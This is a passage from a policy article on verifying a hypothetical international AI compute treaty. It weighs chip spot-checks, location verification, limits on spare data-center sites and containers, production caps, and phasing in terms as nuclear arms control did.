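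Avellar and Grunewald think any single method could be evaded, and recommend combining several. One option is to ask owners to send in randomly chosen chips within 24 to 48 hours. If a tenth of a cluster's chips were missing, a request for 22 chips would include at least one missing chip about 90 percent of the time. They expect little disruption from this, but their evidence comes from older servers. In a GB300 rack, sending in one GPU means draining and removing a tray of four, and a mistake could put the whole rack out of service. Checking serial numbers on site would probably be better for such racks.

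The Chip Security Act, which the US House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed in March 2026, would require a way to verify the location of exported advanced chips. An agreement about exposed sites would also have to cover chips that never leave their home country.

### Limits on spare sites and containers

Limits on prepared spare sites could lengthen a move from three weeks to three months or longer, far more delay than a rule about trucks would cause. But it is hard to define which sites are spare, because operators keep extra capacity for growth and breakdowns, and every new data center stands ready but empty for a while before its racks arrive. A complete ban on ready but empty sites would therefore stop normal construction.

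A milder rule would let companies build sites but require them to declare any empty hall that could cool AI racks. They would also have to wait to install switches and fiber until inspectors approved the racks' arrival. Installing the network then would add two to four weeks, so a move would take 36 to 50 days instead of 22. An inspector who found the network installed before approval would have an early sign of a violation. If the chips for a lawful new cluster of 50,000 GB300s sat idle for those weeks, depreciation would cost the operator about $25 million to $50 million, or roughly 1 percent of the cluster's price. The operator could avoid much of that loss by timing deliveries carefully.

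The rule would do less about existing data centers full of other computers, because a government could order those computers removed. An agreement could require states to declare the largest of these data centers and allow inspections at short notice. Baker notes that nearly all states agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Cloud companies would probably worry more about inspectors seeing customers' data than about revealing addresses, since the locations of many large data centers are already public.

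Containers need a separate rule because the treaty's register lists chips and the connections between them, so an empty container wouldn't appear in it. Declaring each container that could hold AI racks would cost manufacturers and owners little, but a cap on undeployed containers would do more to delay a second cluster. With 100 containers in storage, a state could have one in about 27 days if the pads were ready and it had the chips. Without the stored containers, manufacturing alone would take one to four months. The cap would hurt companies that keep equipment in stock to build quickly for customers, though a small allowance for each owner would limit the damage.

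The remaining constraint is the supply of chips to fill the containers. To prevent stockpiling, the draft treaty would let its governing council limit yearly chip production to what is needed for replacements and modest growth. This term would probably cost ordinary operators the most, because it could raise the price of every new accelerator, even for buyers who never move one.

States could accept these terms in stages. According to Baker, all the strongest nuclear verification systems replaced weaker ones, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Declarations and notice of moves are the easiest terms to start with. Limits on spare sites could follow once inspectors learn how much empty capacity a normal data center business needs.
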